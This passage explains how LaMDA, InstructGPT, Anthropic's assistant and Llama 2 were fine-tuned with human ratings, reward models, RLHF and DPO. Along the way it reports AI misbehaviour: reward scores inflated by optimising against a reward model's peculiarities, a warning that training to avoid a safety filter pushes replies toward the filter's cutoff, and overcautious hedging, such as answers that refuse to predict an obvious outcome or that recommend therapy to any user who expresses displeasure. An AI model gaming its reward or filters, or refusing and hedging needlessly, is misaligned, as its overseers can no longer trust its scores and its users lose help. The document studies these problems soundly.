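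Thoppilan and colleagues conclude that scale alone improves quality but does little for safety. They expected the small effect on safety because pretraining rewards a model for matching its corpus, which contains both safe and unsafe text. Their figures show less of a difference between quality and safety than their summary suggests. Between the smallest and largest base models, safety rose by 3.2 points, but sensibleness rose by only 3.6 and specificity by 3.3. Groundedness rose much more, by 12.9 points, perhaps because a larger model can memorise more facts.

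The annotated data had a much clearer effect. The fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters beat the base model with 137 billion on sensibleness, specificity, interestingness and safety, and lost only on groundedness. The safety filter and the ranking contributed to these scores, so the comparison is between whole systems, not just model weights.

Groundedness reached 73.2% in the full system, but two-thirds of the gain over the base model came before LaMDA was trained to search. The quality ratings may explain this early gain, since annotators were instructed to mark factually wrong replies as not sensible.

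Another of Google's measures, informativeness, is the percentage of all replies that contain a supported claim. It rose from 41.3% for the base model to 50.5% after quality and safety training, and to 62.3% with search. Dividing informativeness by groundedness gives the share of replies that make any claim at all, which rose from 71% to 74% and then to 85%. The share of all replies with an unsupported claim therefore fell from about 30% to 24% after quality and safety training, but only to 23% with search. Search mostly led LaMDA to make more supported claims and did little to reduce unsupported ones.

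LaMDA was safer than the base model and also gave better answers to people who needed help. When Google's researchers asked which essential oils to use for a kidney infection, the base model replied "Uranium," while LaMDA recommended seeing a doctor.

The base model and LaMDA differed most in a test that none of the ratings had targeted. Thoppilan and colleagues had both models play Mount Everest for educational purposes, using only an opening greeting from the mountain to set up the role. Some crowdworkers talked with each model, and others judged whether its messages fitted the role and whether they were helpful, meaning correct and useful.

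| Role | Model | Helpful | Fits the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Everest | Base model | 18% | 85% |
| Mount Everest | LaMDA | 65% | 91% |
| Music recommender | Base model | 31% | 84% |
| Music recommender | LaMDA | 57% | 89% |

The base model could already stay in character as Mount Everest, so fine-tuning had little to add there. But the base model tended not to answer questions. When asked how tall it was, it replied that it was the highest peak on Earth and that the user was probably not worthy of the information, while LaMDA gave the height. About 30% of LaMDA's replies as Everest still contained facts that crowdworkers could not trace to a known source. The test was also small, with 600 turns across the four versions.

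### How small was the annotated data?

Thoppilan and colleagues write that perhaps their most noteworthy finding is how little human-annotated data such progress took, less than 0.001% of the pretraining data. They do not say what unit they used, but a rough calculation in words supports the claim. The pretraining data has 1.56 trillion words, and 0.001% of that is 15.6 million. The three annotated sets contain about 218,000 turns, using the larger figure for quality. They would exceed 15.6 million words only if the average turn were longer than about 72 words, which would be long for a chat message. At 20 words per turn, they come to about 4.4 million words, or 0.0003% of the pretraining data.

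Other ways of counting give slightly higher percentages. The pretraining data contains 13.39 billion conversation messages, and 218,000 turns are 0.0016% of that. LaMDA also seems not to have been trained on its whole corpus. Training ran for 3 million steps of 256,000 tokens, or about 770 billion of the 2.81 trillion tokens available. The annotated data was close to 0.001% of the text used in those steps.

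The percentage understates the human effort. Five people rated each reply in the quality set and three rated each one in the safety set, so annotators assessed replies about 450,000 times. The percentage also excludes the 800,000 turns that the discriminators selected, nearly four times as many as people annotated.

Fine-tuning also took little computation. It used 64 chips for 36 hours, while pretraining used 1,024 chips for almost 58 days, about 600 times as much chip time. These totals don't explain why so little data could change the model's behaviour so much.

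### Changed weights or better selection?

LaMDA's final scores reflect both fine-tuning and the filtering and ranking of candidate replies. Fine-tuning changed the model's weights, which made good replies more likely and taught the model to search. The safety filter and ranking then removed bad candidates without changing what the model tended to generate. Thoppilan and colleagues did not test the fine-tuned generator without the filter and ranking, or the old generator with them, so their figures don't show how much each contributed.

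Selection alone can achieve a good deal, as when better sampling and filtering had raised Meena's score by seven points without further training. The best evidence on how much selection and training each contribute comes from Sparrow, a chatbot from Google's sister company DeepMind that answers questions with evidence from the web. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, tested it with and without selecting from eight candidate replies. They started from a base model with a hand-written example dialogue in its prompt. They trained one version to imitate replies that annotators had approved, and another by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for replies that annotators would probably like. The table shows how often annotators found a reply both plausible and supported by the evidence it cited.

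| Model | Little or no selection | Best of eight candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted base model | 70% | 71% |
| Trained by imitation | 57% | 76% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 68% (best of two) | 78% |

Each figure comes from a few hundred replies at most, so the small differences mean little. But selection added 19 points to the model trained by imitation, the version closest to LaMDA. Without selection, that model did worse than its base model. Training had a clearer benefit for safety, since both kinds made the model break rules less often when people tried to provoke it.

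Generating and scoring several candidates takes extra computation for every message, whereas a change to the weights adds no computation after training. Anyone who runs LaMDA's weights without the filter should not expect 95% of its replies to be safe.

Google kept this arrangement in Gemini. According to Google's *An overview of the Gemini app*, last updated in July 2024, Gemini drafts several versions of a response, removes any that fail a safety check and ranks the rest by quality. Google also trains the model that writes the drafts on selected examples of good answers and on people's preferences between responses.

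Many developers now use a separate classifier for filtering. Ball and Haupt (2025) warn in *Don't Walk the Line* that training a model to avoid being filtered can push its replies towards the classifier's cutoff, where the classifier is most likely to wrongly block or wrongly allow a reply.

### Whose standards, and how good a measure?

The scores measure how far LaMDA met its annotators' standards, and Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in those standards, including in the comparison with people. Crowdworkers wrote replies to a sample of the test conversations. LaMDA came close to them on several measures and beat them on interestingness, but they had little training and no financial incentive to write interesting replies. LaMDA remained well behind them on safety, and on groundedness when the crowdworkers could use the search tools.

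LaMDA's safety objectives reflect American society. Thoppilan and colleagues write that no single set of objectives could suit cultures with conflicting norms. Everyone who created or rated the safety conversations was in the United States, but these participants, especially those who held the conversations, were not typical of Americans.

| | People who held the safety conversations | People who rated the replies |
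|---|---|---|
| Aged 25 to 34 | 56% | 34% |
| Aged 65 or over | 0% | 4% |
| Men | 60% | 53% |
| White | 62% | 41% |
| With a college or graduate degree | 91% | 77% |

Google employees, volunteers and crowdworkers held the conversations. Who they were matters because the second group could rate LaMDA's replies only on topics that these participants raised. Thoppilan and colleagues found that most participants could uncover common problems but not rare ones, which may be more serious.

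They also did not study patterns in how the raters disagreed. To study those patterns, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) later had far more people rate conversations from the same safety corpus for *DICES Dataset*.

Another weakness is that Google combined all the safety objectives into one score. Annotators had recorded which objective a reply violated, but Google trained the discriminator to predict only whether the reply was unsafe. As a result, a developer could not make LaMDA stricter about medical claims and more relaxed about profanity, and a mild violation counted the same as a dangerous one.

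The experiments on Sparrow suggest that this also wasted information. Glaese and colleagues had people try to make a chatbot break particular rules, such as the one against financial advice, in 538 conversations. They trained one classifier to predict whether a conversation was unsafe in general and another to predict whether it broke a given rule. They then tested both on detecting whether a conversation broke any rule. Given one conversation that did and one that did not, the general classifier ranked them correctly 77% of the time and the rule-by-rule classifier 85%. With half the training data, the figures were 69% and 81%, so the rule-by-rule classifier did better with half the data than the general one did with all of it.

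Specific rules also helped the people who were trying to provoke harmful replies. When they had a list of harms but no particular target, they seldom thought to ask for financial advice. A general instruction was still useful, because at least 19 of the conversations with no particular target produced a kind of harm that none of the specific rules covered.

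## How do written answers and rankings change a model?

LaMDA relied partly on a filter and a ranking that ran for every message. In early 2022, OpenAI used human judgements to change a model's weights directly, and its method became the starting point for later chatbots. The method combines demonstrations, comparisons and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a kind of trial-and-error training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes the three steps that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

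### Step one: imitating written answers

OpenAI first needed requests for people to answer. Users of the original GPT-3 rarely typed plain instructions, because the model handled them badly, so OpenAI's contractors wrote the first ones. Some were arbitrary tasks, some came with several worked examples, and others matched uses that customers had described when applying for access. Once OpenAI had a first instruction-following model on its test site, customers' own requests became the main source. OpenAI took at most 200 from each customer. Nearly half of the requests in the comparison set asked for new text, such as a story about a bear that goes to the beach and befriends a seal, while only 8.4% were chat.

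The contractors wrote responses to about 13,000 training prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to predict those responses, making 16 passes over the set. The model's loss on held-out demonstrations rose after the first pass, which developers normally treat as a reason to stop. But further passes improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings. As with BlenderBot, how well the model predicted human text was not a reliable measure of how much people preferred its answers.

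In the post that introduced ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) points out another weakness of imitation. Annotators write demonstrations from their own knowledge, but the ideal answer depends on what the model knows. Suppose an annotator correctly gives the birthplace of a minor poet whom the model hardly encountered in pretraining. Training on that answer encourages the model to state birthplaces confidently, even when it has to guess.

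### Step two: predicting which answer people prefer

For the second step, OpenAI collected rankings on 33,000 training prompts. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine responses from best to worst, most of them from models trained on demonstrations. A ranking of A, B, C, D implies six comparisons: A beats B, C and D; B beats C and D; and C beats D. In general, *K* responses give *K*(*K* − 1)/2 comparisons, so nine responses give 36, and 33,000 rankings contain between about 200,000 and 1.2 million.

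The reward model is a language model whose last layer OpenAI replaced, so that it outputs one number for a prompt and response instead of probabilities for the next token. For a prompt *x* with *K* ranked responses, its loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{(w,l)}\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sum runs over all the pairs, where *y_w* is the winner of each pair, *y_l* is the loser, and *r* is the score. The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability, an assumption that statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives one answer about the blue sky a score of 1.4 and another 0.4, the difference is 1, and it predicts that an annotator will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹), or 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. The loss for the pair is 0.31 if the annotator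 preferred the first answer and 1.31 if the annotator preferred the second. In the second case, training pushes the scores towards each other and eventually reverses their order.

This loss depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged, so a score of 1.4 means nothing by itself. OpenAI set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

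Comparisons from one ranking overlap heavily. When OpenAI shuffled them as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. Processing all the comparisons for a prompt together prevented this and took less computation, since the model had to process each response only once. OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for the chatbot with 175 billion, because it took less computation and training the larger one could be unstable.

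### Step three: optimising the score

No person labelled anything for the third step. OpenAI took 31,000 customer prompts, had the model from step one answer them, and used the reward model to score the answers. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move a model, then made well-scored answers more likely and poorly scored ones less likely. The full objective is to maximise

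$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\pi(z)\big]$$

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model from step one, *y* is a response that π generates to prompt *x*, and *z* is text from the pretraining corpus.

The term with β is the KL penalty. It is named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of that logarithm over the model's own responses, which measures how far π has moved from π₀. If the new model is ten times as likely as the old one to give a response, the penalty subtracts 2.3β from that response's reward. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained only on responses much like the old model's. Its scores for very different text are extrapolations, and optimisation will favour responses whose scores are too high.

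In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They optimised a chatbot against one reward model and scored its answers with both. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model's score rose further and further above the second's, so part of the apparent progress came from peculiarities of the reward model used for training.

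Developers differ on how much the penalty contributes. Bai and colleagues set its coefficient at 0.001. Since the divergence typically stayed below 100, the penalty took less than 0.1 from the score, and they thought it might be unnecessary. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of models, gives coefficients five to ten times as high and describes the penalty as useful for stability and for preventing inflated scores.

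After training on the reward alone, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several academic tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. OpenAI therefore added the term with γ, which mixes in ordinary next-token prediction on pretraining text. This reduced the declines on every test and put InstructGPT ahead of GPT-3 on one, though the model still trailed on translation and two reading tests. A larger KL penalty worked less well, because it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading scores.

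### What the objective aims at

Without the pretraining term, the objective has an exact solution, which shows what RLHF does to a model's probabilities. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

Because *r* equals β log *e*^(*r*/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

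The denominator is not yet a set of probabilities, because it need not add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, *Z*, gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

and the objective becomes

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z$$

Training cannot change the second term, which depends only on the old model and the rewards. The divergence in the first term is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical. The best model is therefore π*, which gives each response a probability proportional to its old probability times *e*^(*r*/β).

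The table applies this to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, using invented numbers and, for simplicity, only three possible responses.

| Response | Reward | Old probability | New, β = 1 | New, β = 0.5 | New, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0 | 60% | 31% | 10% | Almost 0% |
| Correct but too technical | 1 | 35% | 50% | 44% | 0.03% |
| Correct and right for a child | 2 | 5% | 19% | 46% | 99.97% |

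A rare response can become the usual one even if nobody wrote it as a demonstration. But a response with an old probability of zero stays at zero, however high its reward. The last column also shows the danger of a weak penalty. The model gives the same answer almost every time, even if the reward model gave that answer a 2 by mistake. In practice, training stops well before this optimum, so the formula is more useful for predicting which way the probabilities move than for predicting their final values.

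### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the same formula to remove the separate reward model. They solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can calculate *Z*, because it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, and a comparison depends on nothing else. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the chatbot itself:

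$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises this over a fixed set of comparisons. The model generates nothing during training, and there is no PPO.

At the start, π and π₀ are the same model, so both logarithms are zero and the implied probability that the annotator prefers the winner is 50%. Suppose β is 0.1 and both responses are 100 tokens long. If training raises the probability of each token in the winner by 5% and lowers the probability of each token in the loser by 5%, these small changes add up to logarithms of about 4.9 and −5.1. Their difference multiplied by β is 1, which gives an implied probability of 73%, the same as if a reward model had scored the winner one point higher than the loser.

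Each update is larger when the model favours the wrong response more strongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make a model degenerate. In their tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at summarising and at answering single requests. The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the likelihood of the other response falls further.

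The gap between the preferred and rejected responses also makes a comparison more useful than a demonstration of the preferred response alone. Ettinger and colleagues tried both on a version of Olmo 3 that had already been trained on demonstrations. Training it further to imitate the preferred responses made it worse on every test they used, whereas DPO on the same responses, paired with the rejected ones, improved it. The preferred responses were apparently not good enough to imitate, but the model could still learn from how they differed from the rejected ones.

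### What annotators preferred

OpenAI tested InstructGPT mainly by asking its contractors which of two outputs they preferred. The prompts came from customers whose requests were not in the training data. The table shows how often the contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to other versions of GPT-3 of the same size.

| Opponent | Preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
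| GPT-3 with examples of instruction-following in its prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on Flan | 78% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0, like Flan a collection of academic language tasks | 79% |

In the best-known result, contractors preferred the outputs of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. OpenAI's chart supports this by showing each model's score against the same opponent, the large model trained only on demonstrations. The finding is about usefulness to OpenAI's customers and does not mean that the small model knew more. A model can know more and still be less useful if it continues a request with more requests instead of answering it.

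This test favoured InstructGPT in three ways. Customers had written the prompts for earlier InstructGPT models, the judges included the people whose preferences had trained it, and its training rewarded exactly what they were judging. OpenAI checked the first two. The results hardly changed on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and a separate group of contractors, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first group did. The third advantage is harder to remove, but InstructGPT also did better on other measures. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

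Each step improved on the last, from GPT-3 alone, to GPT-3 with examples in its prompt, to the model trained on demonstrations, to the models trained on the reward. Adding the pretraining term made little difference to people's preferences.

The demonstrations alone were unusually effective. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on about a million examples each from Flan and T0, and the resulting models won only 30% and 27% of their comparisons with the model trained on demonstrations for 13,000 prompts. OpenAI attributes the gap to academic collections favouring tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. Those two made up about 18% of customers' requests, while brainstorming and writing new text made up about 57%.

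InstructGPT's improvements were narrower on safety. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. This advantage disappeared without that request, and InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when asked for it. OpenAI had told the contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, so their rankings had rewarded roughly this behavior.

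InstructGPT also answered questions as if their absurd premises were true. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it produced several theories, including that a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. OpenAI suspected this happened because few of the training prompts contained a false assumption.

### From single requests to conversations

OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released in November 2022, using the same three steps but with dialogue data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and could consult a model's suggestions while writing the assistant's part. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT demonstrations, which it rewrote as dialogues. To collect comparisons, it took conversations that trainers had held with the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives and had trainers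 rank them. OpenAI repeated the process several times but did not publish the amount of data.

As in Blended Skill Talk, a trainer who accepts a suggested response with a few changes has mostly chosen it, but the dataset records it as written by the trainer.

Anthropic collected its comparisons during live conversations. Crowdworkers asked a model with 52 billion parameters for help with anything that could be done in text. At each turn they saw two responses, and the one they chose became part of the conversation. Each conversation typically produced about four comparisons. For a second dataset, on harmlessness, the crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the *more harmful* of the two, to explore the model's failures thoroughly. Anthropic reversed those choices for training, so the less harmful response counted as better.

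Bai and colleagues kept the two sets separate because helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. A reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance at predicting choices in the other. This makes sense, since refusing is often both the least harmful response and the least helpful. Training on both sets together largely solved this problem for the reward model. The chatbot was harder to balance, and at one stage it recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

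Bai and colleagues traced this partly to how they had collected the harmlessness data. Crowdworkers always continued with the worse response, so conversations deteriorated from turn to turn. After the first turn, the data contained hardly any thoughtful answers to harmful requests, such as ones that explained why the request was harmful and tried to talk the person out of it. The reward model could learn what to avoid but had few examples of what to do instead. Anthropic eased the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in the final training, and planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response in future.

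Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not train a model to imitate written answers. It started from a model trained to behave as though a set of example conversations always preceded the user's message, which works much like putting those conversations in the prompt. This suggests that demonstrations are a convenient way to get a model whose answers are worth comparing, and that a good prompt can sometimes replace them.

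### Llama 2: a new round for every model

Meta's work on Llama 2 in 2023 shows how developers shifted their spending from writing answers to comparing them. Meta set aside millions of examples from public datasets because a few thousand carefully written ones gave better results, and it stopped collecting written examples at 27,540. When its researchers then compared 180 human-written answers with the model's own, the model's were often just as good. Meta then put more of the annotators' time into comparing answers, and eventually collected more than 1.4 million comparisons.

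Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between responses from two different versions of the model. They also said whether their choice was significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. Meta used these grades by adding a margin to the reward model's loss:

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m\big)$$

When a pair has a clear winner, *m* is large, so the winner's score has to lead by more before the loss becomes small. This helped most on pairs that were easy to tell apart. On Meta's helpfulness test, the reward model picked the annotators' choice 80.7% of the time when they had rated it significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time when they had seen hardly any difference.

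*Llama 2* describes two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Reinforcement learning used the safety score if the prompt might lead to an unsafe response or if the response scored below 0.15 for safety, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Google had used a similar division in LaMDA, where replies had to pass a safety filter before they were judged on quality.

The comparisons arrived in weekly batches, and Meta used them to train five successive versions of the chatbot. Through the fourth version, it used only rejection sampling, in which the largest model generates several answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the developer fine-tunes the model on those picks. LaMDA also generated several candidates and showed the best one, but it had to repeat this for every user, whereas rejection sampling trains the improvement into the model's weights. For the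 last version, Meta applied PPO after rejection sampling.

Repeated rounds of training can also make a model lose abilities. The third version was trained only on the best answers from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta corrected this by including the best answers from all the earlier versions. In a human evaluation on about 4,000 prompts, the finished 70-billion-parameter model beat ChatGPT 36% of the time and tied 31.5% of the time, although the test had no prompts about code or reasoning.

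### Why comparisons of a model's own answers are worth more

Meta collected new comparisons for each version because a better chatbot writes different answers, and a reward model quickly becomes less accurate if it wasn't trained on answers like these. A reward model trained on clumsy answers learns to distinguish them from adequate ones. Once all the chatbot's answers are adequate, the reward model has to distinguish adequate answers from excellent ones, and its training data contains few examples of that difference. Lambert notes that developers call comparisons of the current model's outputs "on-policy", a term borrowed from reinforcement learning and used a little loosely, since outputs from closely related models usually count too. Demonstrations do not have this limitation, because developers usually use them to train a base model and the loss doesn't compare them with anything the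 model wrote.

Anthropic's three batches of data show how the task changes as the model improves.

| What crowdworkers talked to | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | Accuracy of the final reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| The starting model, showing the best of usually 16 candidates | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| RLHF models, replaced about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | None | 67% |

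The better the responses were, the harder it was to predict which one people would choose. Bai and colleagues then tested whether the newer data was more useful. They trained one chatbot on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the first batch and another on about 15,000 from each of the three batches, using the same settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second chatbot.

The datasets were the same size, so the extra value did not come from quantity. But the second chatbot's data was also more varied, because it came from several kinds of model, and Bai and colleagues thought their crowdworkers had probably improved during the project. Either difference could explain part of the advantage.

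More recent experiments have separated the source of the responses from the people judging them. *CroCo* (2026) applied DPO to EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model. The model improved in 10 of 14 settings when trained on pairs of its own responses. When it was trained on pairs written by another model, the gains never exceeded 1.7 points and were often zero or slightly negative.

The advantage does not always hold. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice…?*, fine-tuned three models on either their own responses or a fixed collection of responses from other models. The same automatic judge supplied all the preferences, so only the responses differed. The table shows how much each model's score rose or fell on AlpacaEval 2.0, which counts wins against reference answers and adjusts for length.

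| Model | Score before | Change with other models' responses | Change with its own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, trained on demonstrations only | 8.1 | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | +0.2 | −1.6 |

Only Llama 3, which was already a capable chat model, gained more from its own answers than from other models' in the first round. Zephyr did so once it had improved. After a first round on other models' answers, a second round on its own added 12.5 points, while a second round on the fixed collection added 3.0. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied examples to learn what people prefer, and benefits from its own answers later. A weak model's answers may all be bad in similar ways, so choosing between them teaches it little.

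This fits the history of the method better than a simple rule would. OpenAI and Meta began with written answers, and only then asked people to compare the model's answers. With the help of its example conversations, Anthropic's starting model could already hold a conversation worth judging.

### Which steps remain in use

InstructGPT, the first ChatGPT and Llama 2 are no longer current, but developers still use parts of their training recipes. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace how the recipe changed. For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta kept the reward model only to select answers for the model to imitate. It followed this step with DPO, over six rounds, and did not use PPO. Later that year, Tülu 3 added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests. In January 2025,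 DeepSeek made this kind of reinforcement learning the main part of R1's training.

| Step in InstructGPT | Common practice in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Imitating answers written by people | Imitation remains the usual first step, mostly of answers written by models |
| Training a reward model on rankings | Some developers still do this; others use comparisons directly through DPO |
| PPO against the reward model | Newer algorithms, with programs checking the answers wherever they can |
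| Keeping some pretraining text in the last stage | Rarely part of published recipes |

Olmo 3's training uses imitation, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Ettinger and colleagues tested whether the DPO step was still necessary, and found that reinforcement learning gave better results when it started from the DPO model than from the imitation model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide published in November, still gives these three stages as the standard sequence.

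NVIDIA's models keep a form of RLHF closer to the original. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a reward model that is a language model and generates its judgements as text. Its training data includes human comparisons from the HelpSteer3 dataset, votes from visitors to LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and synthetic safety examples. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the chatbot produces several responses to each prompt, and a reward model of this kind compares every pair. The responses always come from the current model, as Meta and Anthropic wanted, but people don't have to judge them each week.

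The largest change in 2026 is that many developers no longer train one model through all the stages. Lambert and Timbers describe how these developers train separate specialists, for example in mathematics or programming, and then merge them into a single student model. The student writes its own responses, and the specialist for that subject supplies the probabilities the student should have given to each token. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* combines more than ten of these specialists with verifiable rewards and RLHF, and NVIDIA released the reward model along with the chatbot in June 2026. Not every recipe includes this merging. GLM-5's developers still train it in successive stages of reinforcement learning, while Kimi K2.5's developers describe a single stage of reinforcement learning on text and images together and do not mention merging.

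## Who are the annotators, and what are they told to reward?

A reward model learns which responses a particular group of people chose while following particular instructions. If the developer hires different people or rewrites the instructions, the ranking of the same two responses can reverse, which changes what the chatbot learns. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, says that training aligned the model with the contractors' preferences and, through the instructions, with the researchers' own. It does not claim that training aligned the model with human values in general.

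### InstructGPT's contractors

OpenAI found about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It chose them with a screening test, in which candidates

- flagged text likely to provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political material;
- ranked several responses to the same prompt;
- wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which researchers scored from 1 to 7;
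- named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

The researchers had flagged and ranked the items themselves, and looked for candidates who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. They also wanted candidates' written answers to average about 6. The last question stood in for hiring by demographic group, which OpenAI could not legally do. None of the cutoffs was strict, and the final choice was subjective.

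The test therefore favoured people who already judged responses much as OpenAI's researchers did. This probably made little difference on ordinary requests, because a separate group of contractors who had not taken the test also preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's. The test may have mattered more on sensitive requests, which it was designed for.

Only 19 of the contractors answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and seven other countries had one respondent each. About three-quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or over, and 89% had a university degree. LaMDA's safety raters, by contrast, all lived in the United States. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English. For most of the project, the customers who supplied requests had come off a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, so their requests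 also reflected the interests of people close to the company.

### Two definitions of "better"

OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness while it was collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

Suppose a user asks for a glowing review of a restaurant where they have never eaten. One response is a convincing review, and another declines and offers to help review somewhere the user has been. Annotators should prefer the fake review under the training instructions, but probably the refusal under the evaluation instructions.

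As an exception, the evaluation instructions let contractors prefer the more helpful response if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical advice or a loan application. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested they ask themselves which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

OpenAI wrote that truthfulness and harmlessness were what it really cared about, but it put helpfulness first in the data that trained the model. Otherwise it would have had to decide when the model should refuse a request, and it wanted to postpone that decision. The acceptable risk differs from one application to another, and a model that learns to refuse may also turn down innocent requests.

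InstructGPT could hedge even when a question had a clear answer. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, and listed the factors involved before allowing that the pumpkin might break. OpenAI attributed this partly to its instructions, which told contractors to reward "epistemic humility", or honesty about what one does not know. It suspected that the contractors had tended to prefer cautious answers, and that the reward model had learned to score those answers higher.

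The questions on the form also affected what contractors could report. OpenAI first asked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because contractors had to guess how someone would use the text. It then asked narrower questions, such as whether the output was inappropriate for a customer assistant or denigrated a protected group. The instructions changed throughout the project, and researchers settled unclear cases in a shared chat room, so the written instructions never included all the criteria.

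### OpenAssistant's volunteers

Most companies keep their annotated conversations private. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to build a public collection with unpaid volunteers instead of contractors.

| | OpenAssistant |
|---|---|
| Volunteers | More than 13,500 |
| Messages | 161,443, of which 8,576 were synthetic |
| Languages | 35 |
| Quality ratings | 461,292 |
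| Conversation trees started | 66,497 |
| Complete trees | 10,968, containing 92,365 messages |

A conversation tree begins with one request. Several volunteers answer it, others reply to those answers, and each reply starts a new branch. Volunteers then rank the answers to the same message. Each task covers only one step, such as writing a reply or ranking a set of answers, so the conversation can continue when a volunteer leaves. Writing opening requests was so popular that the software used a lottery to choose which ones to continue, and 52,159 trees consist of an opening request that nobody answered.

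The guidelines called for polite, helpful, concise and friendly answers. Their approach to safety was based on informed consent, so volunteers playing the assistant were to explain the dangers of a risky activity and refuse only requests for something illegal or highly inappropriate. Kilcher and colleagues found that models trained on the conversations followed these guidelines closely, although no employer had supervised the volunteers as they wrote the answers.

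Volunteers earned points and places on leaderboards. Writing an assistant's answer earned more points than writing a request, but many of the points came only if other volunteers later ranked the answer highly. This encouraged careful work, but it also rewarded people for writing what other volunteers liked. Moderators had a "Trollboard", which listed the users with the most reports and negative labels.

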